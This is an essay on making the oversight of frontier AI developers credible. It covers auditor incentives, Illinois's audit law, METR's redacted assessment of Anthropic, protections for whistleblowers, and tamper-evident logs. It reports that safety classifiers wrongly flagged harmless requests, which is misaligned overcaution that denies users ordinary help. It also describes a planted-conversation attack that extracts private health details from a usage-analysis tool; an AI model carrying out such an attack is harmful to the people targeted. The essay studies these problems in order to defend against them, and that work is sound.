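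A lack of expertise may be the hardest problem to fix. *AI Regulation*, a 2024 law article, notes that disclosures work only if an agency can tell whether they are accurate. The federal government's AI testing centre still lacked formal authorisation from Congress in June 2026, when a draft bill proposed $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A new Binghamton University research centre with $55 million in funding will help New York, The Paypers reports. The EU can hire outside experts, but the people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that make them, or did until recently, so a strict independence rule leaves fewer to choose from.

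Money for staff is easier to arrange. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper argues for supervising frontier developers as whole companies, as American law does with banks and insurers. New York has moved towards this by putting its AI office inside the department that regulates its financial companies. Large developers must cover the office's costs, with the department setting each one's share, and they can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

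## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the developer be independent?

From 2028, Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. Each developer will choose the auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm again. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their pollution auditors in much the same way, and a randomised trial found that 29 per cent of those audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Changing who picked, paid and checked the auditors cut false reports by 80 per cent. An outside group's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows that an invited assessor can still criticise the company, but also that the company can keep most of the evidence from the public.

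### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

An auditor who finds a serious fault may lose the client by reporting it. Let B be the future business she would lose, q the chance that someone discovers a false report, and D what the discovery would cost her in fines, reputation and perhaps her licence. A false report pays when

B > qD

Suppose an honest report would lose the auditor three more years of fees from a client. If a false report has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, D must exceed 150 years of that client's fees for honesty to be in her financial interest. If the chance is 20 per cent, D must exceed 15 years of fees. If the client would keep her whatever she reports, B is zero and even a small penalty is enough.

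Evidence from credit ratings suggests that concern for reputation only partly solves the problem of an auditor being paid by the developer. The usual argument is that a developer gains nothing from a report that nobody believes, so it has reason to hire a respected auditor, and the auditor has reason to stay respected. But one study compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites this study and reports a direct test of the problem in Gujarat.

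### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, a court order has required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit, in which an auditor visits three times to measure air and water pollution. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

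The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new audit system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' most closely earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

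Under the old system, many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors in the new system reported pollution levels 50 to 70 per cent higher. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the treatment group was also 0.21 standard deviations lower, and most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from accurate readings because the state's pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for them and could have their electricity cut off.

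Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the four parts mattered most, since every treated plant got them all. They found some evidence outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

### What carries over to AI

The result most likely to carry over is that certificates and a limit on years of service weren't enough while the client chose and paid the auditor. The importance of follow-up probably carries over too. The plants seem to have cut their emissions because they expected the board to receive honest readings and act on them.

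The biggest difference between pollution audits and AI audits is measurement. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and take the same reading, but no instrument shows whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Part of an AI audit is still easy to repeat. For example, a developer might promise to run certain tests before releasing a model and to have a named executive sign off the results. A second auditor could check a random fifth of such promises and compare findings with the first.

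AI auditors also have far fewer potential clients. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked for hundreds of plants, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. An AI auditor who loses one client may therefore lose a large share of her income, which makes B large. Random assignment would remove that pressure, but a developer could reasonably object to giving an auditor it did not choose access to its most valuable secrets.

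### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It covers the same large developers as the California and New York laws. The Senate's May draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from 1 January 2028, to have a third party audit their compliance every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

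That rule bans paying an auditor for a favourable report, but an auditor who expects to work for the developer again next year still has a reason to please it. The Act doesn't limit how many years she can stay or appoint anyone to repeat her checks, and its penalties, which match New York's, apply to developers, not auditors. In the inequality, B therefore stays large, and the Act does little to raise q or D.

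The auditor has better access, because she is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. These limits protect trade secrets and leave her with little evidence to support her report if someone later questions it.

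Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

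The auditor also judges a developer mainly against its own promises. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit, with commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer that wants an easy audit can write a vaguer framework. Trade groups that opposed the bill complained that there were no certified auditors or agreed methods yet. NYU's reply that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare seems fair.

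The European Commission appoints its own experts and checks their recent contracts with the developer and its rivals. Illinois doesn't require a check of past contracts and doesn't mention rivals. More importantly, a developer can't replace the Commission's expert with a friendlier one.

The Great American AI Act, proposed by two members of Congress from opposing parties, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. It was still a discussion draft in July 2026. Developers would still hire their own auditors, but an auditor could lose its licence, which raises D. Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates, though, and these did little good without repeat checks.

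Illinois could come closer to the Gujarat trial's design without much new administration. The Act already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering it. Legislators could add audit fees to that charge and let the state assign the auditors and pay a second firm to repeat some of the checks.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses, but it depends on them for access to their models. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases the company refused information as too sensitive, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which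 AI systems build better AI systems). METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

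According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

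METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

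METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic then invited METR back, which is good evidence that at least one developer will tolerate a critical assessor.

### What can readers infer from a redacted report?

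METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

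That is a serious argument, since a public explanation of how to speed up AI research could do harm. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed to them. McCandlish's argument justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from a government official bound to secrecy.

The published evidence is fairly weak by itself. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR's estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what it assumed about the difficulty of the tasks, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. From the published figures alone, a reader could not rule out that Anthropic had barely sped up. The hidden evidence may not settle the matter either, because METR says that much of it had several plausible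 interpretations.

Readers can still learn something from whether an assessor criticises a company or clears it. Suppose that half of all company risk reports understate the danger. An assessor who is afraid of losing access might criticise 30 per cent of the reports that understate it and 2 per cent of those that don't. When she criticises a report, she is right about 94 per cent of the time. When she finds nothing wrong, there is still a 42 per cent chance that the report understates the danger, only slightly below the original 50 per cent. So METR's criticism of the August report deserves weight even though outsiders can't check it, and much more weight than a clean verdict on the same terms would.

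The terms of access matter as much as the findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews it was willing to release. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Illinois lets the developer describe the redactions. Its legislators could improve the Act by giving auditors the right that METR had and by sending the unredacted report to one state official. The Act already exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests.

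### Employees who speak up

Employees may know what a developer has not shown its auditor. Illinois copied California's protections for employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting, or forbid it by contract, if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it has broken the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must update the employee every month and share the reports with the company's directors every quarter, except any director the employee has accused.

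The Illinois Act protects only employees whose job involves the risk of serious safety incidents, although the state's general whistleblower law may help others. It protects them when they report to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to a journalist. The public learned from the *Wall Street Journal* about the argument inside OpenAI over the future Tumbler Ridge attacker. The Act would not have protected an employee who took that story to the newspaper. The attack killed eight people, which is also far below the Act's threshold for a catastrophe, the same as California's.

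The list of protected recipients also omits the independent auditor. METR's assessment relied partly on interviews, and an auditor in Illinois will probably want them as well. An engineer who tells the auditor that a test went badly may have to rely on the general whistleblower law if the company retaliates.

A developer can also try to find out who talked. A company generally needs no warrant to search its staff's work accounts, and the access logs that stop employees from browsing users' chats also show who opened a document shortly before it leaked. The file-access lookups that could expose a reporter's source in a security agency would work just as well on a developer's staff, and the developer has some of the best software for reading their messages. Banning developers from monitoring staff would be unwise, because a spy could steal a model's weights, but a search for a spy looks the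 same in a log as a search for a whistleblower.

The Act forbids retaliation, but it doesn't forbid searching staff accounts for the source of a disclosure, which makes retaliation possible. The Senate's draft doesn't list retaliation among the violations that bring a civil penalty. An anonymous channel protects little when only six people knew the fact disclosed. A better rule would require someone outside management to approve any such search, and would require a log of these searches that the state could inspect.

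### Could a company have its own inspector general?

An inspector general inside an AI company could approve those searches. Unlike a yearly auditor, she would be present when decisions were made, could choose what to examine, and could hear concerns from employees in person. Like government inspectors general, she would need access to far more than the case file, including unreleased models, internal logs and private drafts of risk reports.

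The hardest part of making an in-house inspector independent is her appointment. If the chief executive chose her and could dismiss her, she would have the same reasons to go easy as an auditor paid by the developer, and no other clients to fall back on. Independent directors could instead choose her from candidates approved by a regulator, for a single non-renewable term of perhaps six years. She should be removable only for misconduct or incapacity, and only if an outside arbitrator agrees. Requiring notice of her removal isn't enough. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen federal inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

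The auditor's budget would have to be outside management's control for her whole term. A company can arrange this, as Meta did with the trust that funds its Oversight Board. If she were paid for the full term in advance and couldn't stay on afterward, she would have little reason to please the company.

The auditor would also have to report to someone besides the directors, who owe their first duty to the company. A government inspector general can take a finding to Congress when the agency head ignores it. For a company, the equivalent of Congress would be a regulator with a legal right to the auditor's unredacted reports. Staff who spoke to the auditor would need the same protection as if they had gone to the state.

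Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, which is the closest arrangement so far to having an independent inspector there. If Anthropic can remove them or decide what they disclose, they will depend on its goodwill, as METR did. A voluntary inspector general would have the same weakness, because a company could abolish the post if she found something serious. The post could work if a law created it and fixed her term, budget and right to report outside the company. Even then, years of working alongside the same colleagues might soften her judgement, so the regulator should occasionally send someone else to repeat a sample of her checks.

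## Can the monitoring software itself keep the monitor honest?

An inspector inside a company still depends on its records, and whoever runs the computers can usually edit them. Cryptography can make a secret edit easy to detect. It can also let the public check that officials followed a secret court order without revealing the order. But no log can reveal a search that nobody entered in it. The best remedy is probably to keep the data locked until someone logs the search, and to give the key to somebody other than the monitor.

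### How a tamper-evident log works

A hash function is a formula that turns any text into a short string of characters, called its hash or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.

Suppose a police force logs three searches of its database on a Monday. The fingerprints in this example are invented and have four characters, while real ones usually have 64.

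| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint of this row |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reyes searched for J. Cole, burglary case | none | 7c1e |
| 2. Reyes searched for M. Hart, burglary case | 7c1e | b209 |
| 3. Shah searched for L. Diaz, fraud case | b209 | 40fa |

At midnight the force publishes 40fa, which reveals nothing about the searches.

M. Hart is Officer Reyes's former girlfriend. On Tuesday, a friend of Reyes in the IT department changes the name in entry 2 for him. The entry's fingerprint becomes 91d3, but entry 3 still contains the old one, b209. The friend can correct entry 3 as well, but then its fingerprint becomes e65c, and the force has already published 40fa. Any auditor who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch. If the friend had acted before midnight, nobody would have known, so a force should publish the latest fingerprint every few minutes.

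Website security already relies on this method. Before a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates. The logs arrange digital fingerprints of the certificates in a branching tree, so checking that one certificate is among billions takes about thirty fingerprints. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, a large authority, had issued a certificate for Google's domain without permission.

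Certificate logs work because site owners can search them for their own domain names and because Chrome and other browsers now reject certificates that aren't logged. But a police search works even if nobody logs it, and the people it concerns can't read the log.

### Proving that officials followed a secret order

American judges seal many surveillance orders for a limited time and then forget to unseal them. Forged orders are rarer, but in 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public ledger that would expose both problems.

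When a judge signs an order, she posts a commitment, which is a fingerprint computed from the order and a long random number. It fixes the order's text without revealing it. The random number prevents a suspect from writing out the likeliest orders against himself, calculating their fingerprints and looking for a match. The judge also posts the date when the order's seal expires. On that date she publishes the order and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same fingerprint. If she forgets, everyone can see that the order is overdue.

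The police agency then posts a commitment to the demand it sends to a company, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the demand names the same account as the judge's order. The proof lets anyone check that this is true without revealing anything else. The company posts a similar proof about the data it hands over. The Brooklyn prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge had posted a matching order. If linking a demand to one order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that it matches one of, say, 1,000 orders without showing which.

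Courts could also publish combined statistics without showing each other their figures. Suppose Judge A issued 7 orders and Judge B issued 4. Judge A splits her number into 52, −31 and −14, and sends one piece to each of three appeals courts. Judge B sends them −20, 45 and −21. Each court adds the two pieces it holds, and the results, 32, 14 and −35, sum to 11. No court learns either judge's number. The actual design uses twelve appeals courts, and all twelve would have to collude to uncover a judge's figure.

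Frankle and colleagues tested this on simulated data. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges, slightly more than the number in the whole federal judiciary, took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had passed a threshold, such as ten orders to Google, took tens of minutes for about 250 judges. Creating a proof took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second.

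Stephen Smith, the federal magistrate judge whose complaints about sealed orders inspired the design, hoped court administrators would adopt it once the "proof of concept becomes reality", according to MIT CSAIL (2018), which developed it. No court appears to have done so. The system requires too little computing to explain this. Courts may worry more about tipping off suspects, since in a district with few orders, criminals can infer from even an unreadable commitment that a judge has approved something. Frankle and colleagues suggest letting judges post anonymously on behalf of a whole region.

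The design has two larger gaps. An agency and a company that colluded could post nothing, and Frankle and colleagues rely on a trial judge to notice, although most people under surveillance never face trial. The proofs also don't show whether the surveillance application was honest, so they would not have revealed the FBI's omissions about Carter Page. They could still help the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Frankle and colleagues suggest as another user, by showing whether agencies' recorded demands match its orders.

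### Finding one phone among 150,000

Cryptography can also limit what investigators see. The FBI once caught a bank robber by collecting records of about 150,000 phones that had been near any of three banks during the robberies. Only one phone had been near all three. The FBI also received everyone else's numbers, and no public procedure governed what it did with them.

*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) describes a way to find the one phone without exposing the others. Each number starts out under a layer of encryption from each of several agencies. The same number looks different on each list, so nobody can match numbers across lists. Each agency in turn replaces its layer with a temporary one of another type that makes identical numbers look identical. When all have finished, nobody can read any number, but everyone can see which encrypted value appears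 on all three lists. The agencies then decrypt only that value. If far more values match than they expected, any agency can stop the process by deleting its temporary key.

The original program took 116 minutes to process 150,000 numbers. A later version took 10.5 minutes, according to Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford's *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016). The same paper adapts the method to searches through a suspect's contacts. If each person has 30 contacts, going three steps out reaches 27,000 people, nearly all innocent.

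The method needs several lists, so it wouldn't have helped in *Chatrie*, where police had one robbery and one place. It might help the Ohio detectives, who could compare the 200 accounts that asked about the sprinkler valve with the phones near the warehouse and learn only the overlap. A judge would still have to decide whether processing everyone's encrypted records is a search of everyone. The agencies must also be willing to stop one another, which is doubtful if all of them want to solve the case.

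### Studying conversations without reading them

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool for learning how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. According to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), a model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a second model gives each group a title and summary. A chat about one man's parking fine might go into a group called "dispute traffic penalties". Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information.

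Clio recovered the mix of topics in 19,476 invented chats with known topics with 94 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Human reviewers judged 96 per cent of 200 individual descriptions accurate. The mistakes came mostly from long chats on several subjects, where the model tended to keep the more harmful request and drop the rest.

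Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Because nobody reads the chats, mistakes are hard to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question assumes every user has an attitude to running, Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it. Claude also tends to overstate safety problems.

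Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published groups. They did not identify anyone, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project. The company plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

That audit hasn't settled the question. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built their own copy of Clio and planted conversations in it to make it reveal a particular person's illness. The patients were invented, and the attacker already knew details such as their age and some symptoms. The attack succeeded up to 65 per cent of the time. With Claude models, it worked on about a quarter of targets when the dataset held 1,000 chats and on 2 per cent when it held 100,000.

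Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because outsiders learn the dates of a study only afterwards and their planted chats would have to be picked at random from an enormous number. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher on the study, or an acquaintance, could know much more. The risk seems very small for an ordinary user, but someone with a determined enemy would be safer under a system with a formal guarantee, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the results. Annamalai and colleagues name one such system, Urania, but Tamkin and colleagues found these guarantees hard to apply to written summaries.

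### Patterns or people?

How private these tools are depends on what the company uses them for. Anthropic promises on its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, that Clio never analyses an individual's behaviour. That promise describes research use. When Anthropic used Clio to look for abuse, it dropped the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff could trace results back to accounts.

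Some abuse is visible only as a pattern. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and banned them. Staff needed to identify the accounts only after Clio had found the pattern.

Pattern analysis can't find a lone attacker like the one in Tumbler Ridge. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse. A company that wants to find such a person has to examine individual conversations and know whose they are.

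Checking the classifiers for mistakes, however, does not require names. Clio showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. They had also missed translations of sexually explicit material. These findings are only a guide because the classifiers were checked against another model's judgement. Even so, AI companies could publish similar results about threats of violence, which would give the public some information about mistakes that referral totals leave out.

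### What a log leaves out

A tamper-evident log protects only the entries made in it. The FBI's filtering tool recorded no searches, so a chain of fingerprints would only have preserved an incomplete log. Signing the entries doesn't help either. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, propose signed records of what AI agents do, but they point out that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete or true.

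Even a complete log may lack the facts needed to decide whether someone broke the law. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes a company where one AI agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to message the trading desk. Passing information from the documents to the traders would be a violation, but a list of the two actions can't show whether that happened. The log would have to record where the message's content came from and mark the documents as confidential. By the same reasoning, a log that shows a supervisor approved a search may not show whether the supervisor still had authority to do so. Janssen plans to test the argument on panels of experts but has not yet reported results.

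Fuller logs would help, but they would also create a new store of sensitive data. A list of everyone the police have searched for would be valuable to a blackmailer. The agent records that Kainan and Hershman propose would include prompts, the model's reasoning and its search results, so they could hold copies of messages that access rules protect. Logging is also a way of monitoring staff. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for AI systems and found evidence that employees resist it.

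One way to allow for deletion is to chain together commitments to the log entries, which work like sealed envelopes, and store the text of the entries elsewhere. When a deletion deadline arrives, the agency destroys the text and the random number used in its commitment, and auditors can still verify the chain. But an officer could use deletion to hide a bad search, so the log should record who ordered each deletion and why.

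### Who holds the keys?

When an AI company runs both the monitoring and the log, it can leave an employee's improper look at a user's chats out of the log, or rewrite the entry before publishing a fingerprint of the log. It could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different auditors.

An outside log-keeper would solve part of this problem cheaply. The company would send it a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry within seconds, and the keeper would date the fingerprint and show the same list to everyone. The keeper would never see a conversation, so a breach would expose little. Because a keeper paid by the company might agree to backdate an entry, the company should use at least two. No keeper could detect an entry whose fingerprint the company never sent.

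A split key protects the log's contents. The company encrypts the log and divides the key among, for example, itself, a court and a privacy regulator. Suppose each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request and a 5 per cent chance of blocking a proper one.

| Who must agree | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
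| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring any two of the three looks like the best compromise, because the company alone could neither open the log nor keep an investigator out. But the figures are based on the assumption that the holders act independently. Three agencies whose heads one president can dismiss might behave like a single holder.

Combining the two arrangements would also discourage unlogged searches. The company would encrypt stored conversations, and the outside keeper would hold part of the key and release it only in exchange for a log entry. A reviewer could then not open a flagged chat without leaving a record, just as a website cannot use an unlogged certificate in Chrome. But the company's computers must read every message to answer it, so the company could keep a second, unencrypted copy. Someone would have to inspect its systems to rule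 that out.
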